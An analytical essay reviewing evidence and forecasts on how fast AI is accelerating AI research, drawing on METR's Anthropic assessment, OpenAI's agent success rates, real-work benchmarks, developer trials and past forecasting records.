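METR tried to measure the overall effect from inside Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR sent a team equivalent to two and a half full-time employees there for about eleven weeks, ending on 29 October 2026. The team interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free model use for the work. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

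The main measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the ECI. METR estimates that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the scores give multiples from 1.1 to 2.9. Overall, METR judges that Anthropic is improving its models at around twice the earlier rate on well-specified tasks, but it would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

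The speed-up falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. According to Bot Mutiny, METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. If the earlier figures were too low, part of the speed-up is not real. For forecasting the whole frontier, the 1.4 deserves at least as much weight as the figure for Anthropic alone, because one company can speed up while the best model in the world improves at the usual rate.

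The result also depends on unreleased models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that the public models alone fit a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview with no other change of pace. (RSI means recursive self-improvement, AI that improves AI.) Adding the latest internal models raised Anthropic's earlier estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. This makes a one-off jump less likely, but outsiders can't test those internal models.

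### How much of the speed-up is due to AI?

METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration, but thinks other factors probably played a larger part when it began in late 2025.

The evidence that AI caused Anthropic's speedup is much weaker than the evidence that the speedup happened. METR compared Anthropic with its own past and had no similar company working without AI as a control. EconoTimes reports that METR cited no decisive evidence of the cause. Anthropic could redact anything that was not already public, and METR states that Anthropic removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic's reason was that the information could speed up other developers. Much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations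 were unsure how to combine it, so the full report would not settle the cause either.

Tadepalli accepts the speed-up but disputes the 80%. If AI makes researchers more productive, Anthropic has a strong incentive to give them proportionally more compute for testing their ideas. When labour and research compute grow by the same factor, labour accounts for 55% of the combined effect under the formula, which reduces AI's share from 80% to 44%. The argument assumes that Anthropic did expand research compute in proportion, which Tadepalli infers from the company's incentives. METR's finding is about training compute, not research compute, so it doesn't contradict this assumption.

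A speed-up in AI research that came from AI labour alone could continue if chips ran short, but one that also needed a matching increase in research compute would slow down.

METR had been sceptical of Anthropic's evidence before. In May 2026 it reviewed the company's February risk report and found that a staff survey about AI research automation provided little evidence, because of its small sample, its framing and its coarse questions (METR, 2026). Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no". According to Mowshowitz, METR's researchers had not expected much acceleration either, and the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had forecast an acceleration of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. This makes it less likely that METR found a speed-up because it was looking for one.

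Anthropic's public account was more cautious than its private one. In August it wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one leading indicator in that version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the models of 15 July posed little catastrophic risk, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

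That threshold concerns AI-driven progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much. On 10 November Anthropic said it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models rather than on what it had observed from current ones.

### What companies count, and what experiments can test

Anthropic also estimates, using ratings by its own models, that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development under human supervision in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. If that 26% took no time and the rest went at the old speed, Amdahl's law would give an overall speed-up of only 1.35 times. Doubling the overall speed would therefore require AI to speed up much of the work that people still lead, or a contribution from something besides AI.

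OpenAI estimates that its agents do three days of work for every day its human researchers do, according to Kahn (2026) in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*. In *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, OpenAI says it has reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Agents succeed without help on 46% of OpenAI's own two-to-four-hour research tasks, according to Udinmwen (2026) in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*.

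Counts of agents' working days don't measure how fast the models improve, and OpenAI expects overall progress to lag behind its activity figures because research has many potential bottlenecks. OpenAI's November sequel, also called *Research acceleration* (2026), tracks the company's own version of the ECI alongside lines of code and experiments. Of the three, the index is the most useful for forecasting. On Epoch AI's public version, OpenAI rose from 150 points with GPT-5 in August 2025 to 166 with GPT-6 Astra, 13 to 15 months later. That is 13 to 15 points a year, about the same rate as the whole frontier since September 2024. OpenAI's released models therefore show no doubling like the one METR found at Anthropic, though its unreleased models might.

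A randomised experiment could in principle isolate AI's contribution. METR ran one in early 2025 and found that experienced open-source developers took about 20% longer with AI tools. They believed AI had made them about 20% faster, which is a good reason to distrust self-reports. The tools have changed so much since then that the result is now mainly of historical interest.

METR tried to repeat the trial with newer tools, but many developers refused to take part if they might have to work without AI. Becker, Rush and colleagues think this probably makes AI look less helpful than it is (*We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, 2026). They also could not reliably measure how long developers spent on a task while running several agents at once.

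METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a way round the recruitment problem. In this pilot, METR randomly assigned participants to use either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5, and gave them eight hours of active working time to make a model-training script run faster. The Fable 5 group took about 4.4 hours to match the Opus 4.6 group's eight-hour results, a 1.8-fold speed-up. Fable 5 came out only four months after Opus 4.6, so this result strongly supports the first of Davidson's stages for this kind of task. But the pilot covers a single task on which a computer can check progress immediately, and it compares two AI models rather than work with and without AI.

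### Can models choose good experiments?

Much of the work that people still lead depends on research taste, the ability to choose problems, design experiments and interpret the results. If models lack it, taste becomes the slow part in Amdahl's formula. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests how well models design and interpret experiments on problems chosen for them. Its eight tasks include selecting training data and modelling human preferences.

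The model under test proposes each experiment in words. A fixed coding agent, built on Claude Opus 4.8, writes and runs the code and reports the results, so the model's coding skill doesn't affect its score. Each attempt can use up to 40 hours on a single H100 chip. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts to work under the same conditions without AI advice, at least two on each task, and used the best human attempt as the standard.

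The main score is a compute multiplier. If a model needs 20 chip-hours to reach a result that took the expert 40, its multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3 (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37) at about a thirtieth of the experts' cost. Among frontier models, the multiplier doubled every 14 months until December 2025. Since then it has doubled every three months (interval 1.7 to 5.0 months).

Yet the models' final results, measured relative to the experts', doubled every 14.6 months throughout, with no acceleration. The two trends can diverge because most runs make their largest gains early. If an expert improves quickly for ten hours and then barely improves over the next 30, a model that does slightly better from the start may match the expert's final result in half the time. The three-month doubling thus shows that models use less compute to match an expert's result, which helps a company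 short of chips, but it doesn't show that their discoveries are improving at that rate.

TasteVal also leaves out the choice of problem, and its tasks have quick feedback. Models did worse than people on a different test, *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), which asked them which of two AI safety research proposals was better. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the benchmark's expert preferences 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for human researchers and 50% for guessing. This fits the pattern in other fields, where models are strongest on work with a clear score. The slow part of research may therefore be shifting from designing experiments to choosing which questions to study.

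### The same evidence, different forecasts

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that doubling a company's overall progress means speeding up its researchers far more than twofold. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and saw only the redacted version. The reasoning has three steps:

- Training compute contributes part of progress at its usual rate, so algorithmic progress has to more than double. Cotra uses a range of two to three times.
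- Algorithmic progress depends on both labour and experiments. If they matter equally, the labour uplift has to be the square of that number, or four to nine times.
- Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the uplift has to keep growing to sustain the new pace. Cotra guesses that it is now about ten times.

Anthropic staff informally report an uplift of about 12 times, which agrees with this, but METR's early trial shows how unreliable such impressions can be. The required uplift also depends heavily on which version of the speed-up we start from. The table applies the first two steps, using the simple growth account's split of 41% for compute and 59% for algorithms.

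| Starting estimate | Overall speed-up due to AI | Algorithmic progress | Labour uplift needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times (all developers), 80% due to AI | 1.3 | 1.5 | 2.4 |
| 1.9 times (Anthropic), 80% due to AI | 1.7 | 2.2 | 4.9 |
| 2 times, all due to AI | 2.0 | 2.7 | 7.3 |

The lowest value in the range, 2.4, is close to Kwa's estimate from code output in the spring. Cotra's estimate of ten is about four times as high. By Amdahl's law, a tenfold uplift requires AI to be speeding up more than 90% of researchers' original work already, so anyone who thinks judgement still takes up a fifth of their time has to reject Cotra's estimate. If Cotra is right, and each gain in ability raises the uplift further, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

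The AI Futures Project draws a similar conclusion. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) put the AI-driven speed-up at 1.7 times. All of them now think a Superhuman AI Researcher will likely arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down substantially. That milestone is roughly the point at which a company would rather keep only its AI researchers than have the best human team without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually everything before 2028. They used several methods to reach their dates.

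| Method | Predicted arrival of the Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Their detailed model, keeping only runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up by November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Straight-line extrapolation of research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extrapolation of AI's effect on research per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Extrapolation of Anthropic's automation levels | late 2027 |
| Extrapolation of staff reports of labour uplift | mid-2028 |

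The agreement between these methods is less impressive than it looks, because most of them rely on METR's report or on Anthropic's own figures. The first method also relies on the extreme cases of a model that has just failed, because it keeps only the runs that match. Three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November, and Lifland and colleagues could not establish why the model failed. When they also require a speed-up of 1.2 in May, the predicted date moves later.

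Davidson agrees with them that full automation of AI research now looks much closer, but is less sure what happens afterwards. Davidson's view of the first stage of the loop changed a lot, because a moderate rise in ability brought much more research labour. Davidson's view of the second stage changed less. A roughly twofold speed-up without faster compute growth rules out the view that labour is useless unless compute keeps pace, but compute could still become the limit later. For the third stage, Davidson thinks that some recent gains, such as those from reinforcement learning, came because progress was easier than expected. This is slight evidence that extra research effort yields a lot of progress.

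Davidson's update on the second stage is vulnerable to Tadepalli's objection. If Anthropic expanded research compute along with AI labour, the past year does not show what labour can do when compute is fixed, so the condition for a self-sustaining acceleration remains untested. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis. A company that can still buy chips could also avoid a bottleneck for a year even if the loop cannot run on fixed compute. Davidson expects fully automated research to make AI progress two to three times as fast even if the loop fades.

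The researcher Ege Erdil, in a debate that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published in November 2026, gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion producing AI better than any human expert before 2029, and a median date of 2040 for full automation. A date of 2040 rather than 2027 requires a different premise about the remaining work, either that some necessary part will remain impossible to automate for a decade or more, or that the need for experiments and compute will slow even very capable AI researchers. Doubts about METR's number can't explain the gap, because if the true speed-up were half as large, work that the AI Futures Project expects to take one year would take about two.

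## Checking the trend against real work

How much research work remains for people depends on which ordinary assignments agents can do. Until autumn 2026, outsiders had to infer this mostly from benchmarks. In November, OpenAI published agents' success rates on tasks that its researchers had given them during their work. The figures cover two dates and two task lengths, which is enough for a rough comparison with METR's chart.

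### What agents finish at OpenAI

OpenAI grouped the tasks by how long each would take a person and estimated how often agents completed them without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the rates.

| Human time for the task | Success in March 2026 | Success in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

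We can use METR's equation to convert these rates into time horizons if we assume that every task is as long as the geometric midpoint of its band, which is 2.8 hours for the shorter band and 5.7 hours for the longer one. The calculation is easiest in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. Log-odds are zero when the chance of success is 50%.

In March the log-odds were ln(0.23/0.77) = −1.21 for the shorter band and ln(0.13/0.87) = −1.90 for the longer one. The midpoints are one doubling apart, so the slope, b, is their difference, 0.69. The log-odds reach zero at a task length 1.21/0.69, or about 1.7, doublings shorter than 2.8 hours, which puts the 50% horizon in March at about 0.85 hours. The same steps give the other values.

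| | March | October | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slope | 0.69 | 0.46 | – |
| 50% horizon | 0.85 hours | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

This is a rough two-point fit. A curve with two adjustable numbers can always pass exactly through two points, so the data can't show whether it is the right curve.

The 50% result is still fairly solid, because the October horizon is close in length to the tasks OpenAI measured. The five-month doubling time is somewhat longer than the 3.6 months in METR's November update, but the published percentages are rounded to whole numbers, and that rounding alone means the doubling time could be anywhere from about four to six months. At 50% reliability, AI performance on real work at OpenAI seems to have improved nearly as fast as performance on the benchmarks.

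The 80% result is much weaker. Success rates in both bands are far below 80%, so the fit must extend the curve to tasks about ten times shorter than those in the 2–4 hour band. Rounding alone allows a range of 9 to 17 minutes in March and 12 to 21 minutes in October, so the 80% horizon could have more than doubled or could have shrunk.

Extrapolating from the 80% horizon can therefore be very misleading. At one doubling every 19 months, the horizon would take more than five years to reach 2.8 hours. But if the log-odds of success on 2–4 hour tasks keep rising as they did from March to October, agents will succeed on 80% of those tasks in about ten months. Both forecasts use the same four percentages, but the second stays closer to what OpenAI measured. Its trend can't continue for long either, because the success rate on 4–8 hour tasks is rising faster and would overtake the rate on 2–4 hour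 tasks in just over a year.

### Changes in what researchers delegate

The success rates also depend on which tasks researchers choose to delegate. From 1 August to 18 October, agents succeeded without help on 79% of jobs that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but on only 25% of jobs that involved writing code for inference and serving, the software that runs a finished model for its users. On the fitted curves, a gap that large corresponds to an 11-fold to 39-fold difference in task length. Some of the gap may reflect a real difference in length, if monitoring jobs are shorter.

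A change in the mix of tasks can therefore look like progress. Suppose a band contains only these two kinds of task, and researchers raise the share of monitoring jobs from 20% to 40%. The overall success rate rises from 36% to 47%, even though the agents are no better at either kind. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI gave a similar warning, saying that the figures do not isolate changes in capability.

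The bias could also be in the opposite direction. OpenAI found in its September report that researchers were delegating longer and more high-level tasks as the year went on. If the tasks within each band also became harder, the agents improved by more than the success rates show.

That earlier report used a different method, so its success rates can't be compared directly with the November figures. It found that over half of the successful 4–8 hour tasks in the preceding six months had needed at least one human intervention. The November figures count a task as a success only if the agent finishes it without human help, so an agent that needs one correction halfway through a day's work has failed, even though it may still have saved the researcher most of the day.

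### Naam's argument that the benchmarks are misleading

Naam uses OpenAI's figures, and similar ones from Google, to argue that benchmark-based forecasts are badly wrong about what AI can do now and how fast it is improving. Naam compares horizons at an 80% success rate, using ECI scores to estimate a benchmark horizon of 26.7 hours for the best model on 1 September 2026. That is 133 times OpenAI's real-world horizon and 177 times Google's, which implies real-world horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes.

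Naam's explanation is that benchmark designers need tasks that a computer can mark as right or wrong, which favours clear-cut work over messy real jobs. Epoch AI gave much the same reason for doubting that the speed-up it measured extends to all kinds of work.

The evidence for the direction of the gap is convincing, but the gap's size depends heavily on the comparison. The 80% horizon of 26.7 hours is high. METR's 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than its 50% horizons, so 26.7 hours implies a 50% horizon of more than 100 hours. At five ECI points per doubling, Claude Fable 5, which held the record on 1 September, would have a 50% horizon of about 20 hours and an 80% horizon of roughly three and a half to five hours. The gap with OpenAI would then be about 20-fold. Naam's own comparison of benchmark and real-world results for matching models also gives smaller ratios, 33 for OpenAI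 and 41 for Google.

METR and OpenAI may also measure human time differently. METR times people who are new to the task, and its own engineers were 5 to 18 times faster on familiar code. If OpenAI's estimates assume a researcher who already knows the code, its 12-minute task could take one to three and a half hours on METR's scale. That would shrink the 33-fold gap to between two- and sevenfold, which is far smaller than 133-fold but would still matter to anyone who uses METR's chart to judge which jobs AI can take over.

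Naam finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend predicts. This slower growth matters more for forecasting than the rest of Naam's argument, and a constant difference in human speed can't explain it. The two-point fit gives a doubling time of 19 months, which seems to support the finding, but small changes in the assumptions remove most of the gap from METR's trend.

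| Assumption | 80% horizon in March | 80% horizon in October | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each month has its own slope | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |
| Both months have a slope of 0.6 | 8 minutes | 31 minutes | 3.6 months |
| A fifth of the tasks are impossible | 19 minutes | 44 minutes | 6 months |

The second row uses a slope typical of METR's own tasks and matches all four of OpenAI's success rates to within two percentage points. Differences of a point or two in the data therefore determine whether we infer very slow growth or growth as fast as METR's. OpenAI may have used enough tasks for such differences to be meaningful, but we shouldn't base a forecast on them without knowing how many tasks there were.

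The last row addresses one of three objections that Naam lists and answers. Some delegated tasks may be impossible, for example because an experiment rests on a mistaken idea or the agent can't access a file it needs. Few tasks in METR's suite are impossible, since people completed most of them. If a fifth of OpenAI's tasks were impossible, even a perfect agent would score only 80%. The table counts success only among the possible tasks, which makes the horizons longer and their growth faster. The real share of impossible tasks is unknown, and it would be useful to know how often OpenAI's researchers succeed at comparable tasks themselves.

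Another objection is that the ECI might not be the ideal measure. This has some merit, because the conversion from ECI points to hours is based on weaker models and accounts for much of the 26.7-hour figure. The objection doesn't affect OpenAI's success rates.

The third possibility is that Anthropic is far ahead of the companies whose data Naam used. Public models' scores don't support this. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place on the ECI in October, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon tied with Claude Fable 5.1. A 33-fold gap is five doublings, or about 25 ECI points. An unreleased Anthropic model might be somewhat ahead, but a lead of that size would equal nearly two years of progress at the recent rate.

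Google's own conclusions are closer to Naam's than to the fastest forecasts. In its safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google found that AI was automating some components of AI research and development while people remained involved, with no significant end-to-end acceleration. METR reached a different conclusion about Anthropic. The two companies may really differ, since one company can adopt agents earlier or more thoroughly than another with models of similar ability.

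Naam asks Anthropic to publish data as detailed as OpenAI's, which would help. Rerunning a fixed sample of past assignments with every new model would also help, because researchers' choices about what to delegate would no longer affect the trend. Success rates for tasks of 10 to 30 minutes would show directly the task length at which agents succeed 80% of the time. For now, OpenAI's figures support a lower starting point for real work than METR's chart suggests, but they don't show a slower rate of growth.

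### Epoch AI's test on its own jobs

OpenAI's figures come from a company that builds agents and employs expert programmers. Epoch AI tested models on a different kind of office work, the jobs of its own staff. In February Anson Ho, a senior researcher there, had tried to automate their own job. The models failed every task, and Ho forecast that this would change by the end of the decade.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a larger version. The October round gave six models 11 tasks, including graphic design, planning research projects and drafting short articles. The models had to gather context and use tools, and Epoch AI judged the results by the standards it applies to people. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65% of the available marks.

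In November, Hong reported a new round that included GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2. Astra averaged 65% again, while Fable scored 17 points higher, at about 82%. None of the six models in the round met Epoch AI's standard for an employee on any task, though two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre.

Two of the readings of "steady" look very different in these results. If the two rounds are comparable, the best average score rose by 17 points within weeks. Models still could not do any of the tasks to an employee's standard. This can happen because a report can earn most of the marks for its data, charts and writing but be unusable because it misses the main finding.

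The two leading models also roughly tie on the ECI but differ by 17 points on real tasks, so the index may be a poor guide for choosing between models for a particular job. With so few tasks, though, being unusually good or bad at two or three of them can change a model's average a lot.

Hong also found that models tended to reuse existing ideas, rely on their first attempts and have difficulty picking out the key findings. They rated their own output above better human work. An employer therefore can't solve the problem by asking the same model to check its answers, and people still have to check them.

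### Professional tasks and freelance projects

GDPval, a broader test that OpenAI introduced in September 2025, uses tasks from 44 occupations. Experts compare a model's work with a professional's without knowing which is which. In the first results, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the professional in just under half of the comparisons. By December 2025, OpenAI was reporting about 71% for GPT-5.2.

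The Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI published in October 2025, gave a very different result. It tests AI agents on 240 projects that freelancers had been paid to do, such as architectural designs, animated videos and computer games. The best agent completed only 2.5% of them to a standard that a reasonable client would accept.

All these results are about a year old or older and describe models several generations behind today's, so they are poor evidence of what AI can do in December 2026. They still show how much results depend on the definition of real work, since two careful tests published about a month apart produced scores near 50% and 2%. GDPval's tasks come with a written brief and the files needed to complete them, and a good document or spreadsheet is usually enough. Many of the freelance projects require several kinds of file that must fit together,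 and a client may reject the whole project because of one broken part.

Researchers have not agreed on which jobs such a test should include. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) criticise GDPval for choosing fields by their share of the economy. They argue that AI's effects are very uneven and that researchers tracking the frontier should test where the best models will matter most. Their benchmark, GDPx, has 206 tasks in 11 fields, including chip design, law, biology and finance, but not government or real estate. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall, although they judged it bad at software engineering.

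Testing only the fields where AI should do well is a sensible way to compare frontier models, but it can't show how broadly they are gaining new abilities. It will miss a field where AI has stalled. To find out whether AI is taking on new kinds of work at a steady rate, a test needs a sample of occupations fixed in advance, including those where nobody expects AI to do well.

### Trials with software developers

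Even good results on whole tasks don't show how much time AI saves people. METR measured this directly in trials with developers. In the early-2025 trial, 16 developers did 246 tasks in projects they knew well, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each task. They took about 20% longer when they could use it.

In METR's 2026 follow-up, by contrast, developers from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with newer tools, and newly recruited developers took 4% less. Both intervals included no effect. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that more recent models speed developers up materially. The true speedup was probably larger than estimated, because the figures leave out developers who refused to work without AI and tasks that others withheld.

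AI users went from taking 20% more time than people without AI to taking 18% less, so their relative speed rose by about half. Over roughly the same period, the best time horizon rose from one hour with Claude 3.7 Sonnet to more than five hours with Claude Opus 4.5. The productivity estimates are too uncertain to give a rate for converting longer horizons into faster work, but they show that a fivefold longer horizon need not make work nearly five times as fast. Developers still have to explain the task, read the code and fit it into a project.

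One reason is that passing tests is a lower standard than being useful. METR reported in a March 2026 note that project maintainers would not accept many of the changes that pass SWE-bench, a popular benchmark of programming repairs. A change can fix the bug and still be hard to read, duplicate existing code or break the project's conventions. For tasks like these, AI systems show a new ability on the benchmark before projects can use it without extra human work.

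### Counting the tasks people use AI for

The Anthropic Economic Index is the closest thing to a direct count of the new types of tasks people use AI for. Anthropic samples conversations with Claude and matches them to O*NET, a US government database of the tasks in each occupation. In the first report, in February 2025, about 36% of occupations used AI for at least a quarter of their tasks. In January 2026, Anthropic put the share at 49%.

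By this measure, AI use spread to a third more occupations in about a year, far less than the growth in the time horizon. The two numbers can't grow in the same way, because a share of occupations can't exceed 100%. The rate of 13 points a year probably won't hold, since in many of the remaining occupations people mostly work with their hands or with other people. If it did hold, the remaining 51% would cross the same threshold in about four years.

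The January figure also combines data from all the reports up to then. Once Anthropic has observed Claude being used for a task, the task stays on the list, so the count can't fall. Larger samples also pick up rare uses that existed all along. Some of the 13 points may therefore reflect better detection. The index covers only Claude, so a new product or a different group of customers can change it even if AI's abilities stay the same.

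Above all, a conversation about a task is weak evidence that the model did it well. A lawyer who rewrites most of Claude's first draft adds as much to the count as one who sends the draft out unchanged. To count task types gained at a stated level of reliability, Anthropic would need to combine the matches with success rates like those OpenAI now publishes. A yearly report on the share of a fixed list of tasks that AI completes to a usable standard would test the everyday claim about steady progress better than any index of benchmark scores.

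### Why use can run behind or ahead of ability

People may put off using a capable model because it doesn't save them money. Suppose a one-hour task costs $10 in model use and the result takes 15 minutes to check. For a worker who costs $30 an hour, running the model and checking its output costs $17.50, so the model has to succeed at least 58% of the time to save money. For a researcher who costs $300 an hour, a 28% success rate is enough. The same model at the same price can therefore be common in AI laboratories and rare in most offices. Kan and colleagues argue that Claude Fable 5.2 is already too expensive to be worth using for many tasks.

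Most jobs also include a lot of work that no language model can do yet. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) considers Fable 5.2 almost as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer, but points out that using a computer is only one part of most jobs. A model that does a nurse's paperwork perfectly may save time for years before it changes how many nurses a hospital hires, because the hospital still needs nurses for the rest of the work.

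The need to check a model's work can limit how much of it gets used, even when the model succeeds. When OpenAI released its collection of mathematical results in October, it withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error and revised fourteen others, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Mathematics is unusually easy to check, and OpenAI had computer-verified proofs for many of the results. A company that used agents to produce hundreds of contracts or engineering plans couldn't verify them this way, so it could use only as many as its lawyers and engineers could check.

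Use can also grow faster than ability. At OpenAI, the median researcher's daily agent use, valued at list prices, rose from a little over $600 in mid-August to $2,400 in October. Emberson finds in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* that this fourfold rise in two months was part of a broader trend. By contrast, the success rate on 2–4 hour tasks took seven months to double. The value of use can rise when researchers switch to more expensive models or agents process more text per task, so it is a poor measure of how much work gets done.

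Some of the growth makes sense even at a success rate of 46%. Trying an agent takes a researcher very little time, and for more than two thirds of OpenAI's researchers, the daily peak averaged at least four agents running at once. If four attempts at the same task were independent, at least one would succeed 91% of the time. The actual benefit is much smaller because agents tend to succeed on every attempt at a task or fail on every attempt. Repeated attempts also help little unless the researcher can quickly tell which one worked.

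Researchers may also value agents for more than finished tasks. In a survey of 101 people at OpenAI, the median respondent would give up 40% of the team's headcount to keep frontier agents for three months, which implies that six people with agents are worth ten without them. But the choice was hypothetical, and METR's first trial shows that people can badly misjudge how much time AI saves them. The Rundown AI reports that, in interviews, OpenAI's researchers criticised the agents' research judgment and complained of "AI slop", but credited OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, with helping to generate key insights for training GPT-6.2 Astra.

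Better evidence that AI has taken over a kind of task is that people stop doing it. In OpenAI's September report, for example, agents had become good at troubleshooting the company's internal research systems, and researchers posted fewer requests for help in one of the main support channels, apparently without moving them to another channel staffed by people. Attendance also fell during 2026 at regular sessions that several teams held to help colleagues with failing experiments, and one team stopped holding them. However, high-level planning still made up a minimal share of what the agents wrote.

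## Putting a range on the forecast

Agents have already taken over some kinds of work at OpenAI. Anyone planning for the next kind needs a range of dates as well as a best guess, and past forecasts of AI progress show how wide that range should be.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

In August 2021 the Berkeley professor Jacob Steinhardt launched a contest in which professional forecasters predicted the best scores on four AI benchmarks. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the record was then 6.9%. The forecasters expected 12.7% by 30 June 2022, but the actual score was 50.3%. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams, they expected 57.1% and the result was about 68%. Both results were in the far tails of the forecasters' distributions, as *AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt, 2022) shows. However, models' resistance to images altered to fool them improved somewhat more slowly than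 forecast.

The size of the MATH error was partly due to luck. Google's Minerva raised the record from about 7% to 50.3% on the day the question closed. If that result had come a day later, the forecasters would have looked too optimistic. When progress comes in jumps, a forecast can get the general pace right and still miss badly on a particular date.

Forecasts were better the next year. Steinhardt (2023), in *AI forecasting two years in*, reports that the MATH result fell at the 41st percentile of his own forecast and the MMLU result at the 66th, and that the public forecasting site Metaculus did about as well. In a separate tournament, superforecasters (generalists with strong forecasting records) at first gave a 5% chance that the best MATH score would exceed 55% in 2024, but it reached 69.6% in June 2023. AI experts did better, though they may also have been too confident about extreme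 outcomes.

METR's 2025 projection shows how a careful trend line can miss. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* gave an 80% interval of mid-2028 to mid-2030 for when the 50% time horizon would reach one working month, or 167 hours. Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of 16 hours in April 2026, which is 3.4 doublings short of that. Even at the old rate of one doubling every seven months, the horizon would reach 167 hours in spring 2028, before the interval begins. At the recent rates of one doubling every 3.6 to 4.3 months, it would do so between April and June 2027.

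The interval covered noise in the tasks, runs and models. It left out changes in the trend and differences between the tests and real work, which METR considered the larger sources of uncertainty. METR also projected from the faster 2024–25 trend that one-month tasks could be possible by early 2027, but it had little confidence in this projection because it rested on seven models. So far the faster projection looks more accurate.

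Some people instead expected progress to slow. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* (2025) describes much discussion at the end of 2024 about whether scaling was hitting a wall. Within weeks, OpenAI announced o3, which raised the record on FrontierMath from 2% to 24%. OpenAI's pre-training was barely improving, but reinforcement learning continued to advance the frontier.

That discussion prompted a survey, which 421 people answered between November 2024 and January 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares their median forecasts for the end of 2025 with the actual results.

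| Question | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; human standard = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming repairs) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cyber-security) | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

The benchmark forecasts were good overall, but the revenue forecast was low by almost half, even though these respondents expected faster progress than most people do. An outdated starting figure explains only part of that error. Even with the correct figure, the fastest growth in the range that many respondents assumed would have given only $19.2 billion in revenue.

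Forecasts for 2026 went wrong sooner. For *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked both groups in April and May to predict the longest 80% time horizon by the end of the year. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 hours among superforecasters. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for Mythos Preview.

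### Did trend lines beat judgement?

A recent trend line would have done better than the 2026 panel. In January, METR had published a rate of one doubling every 131 days, at which 1.5 hours in April becomes 5.8 hours by the end of December. The old rate of one doubling every seven months gives 3.5 hours, almost exactly what the experts and superforecasters predicted. Epoch AI suspects that some forecasters also went wrong on Cybench because they did not extrapolate the existing trend.

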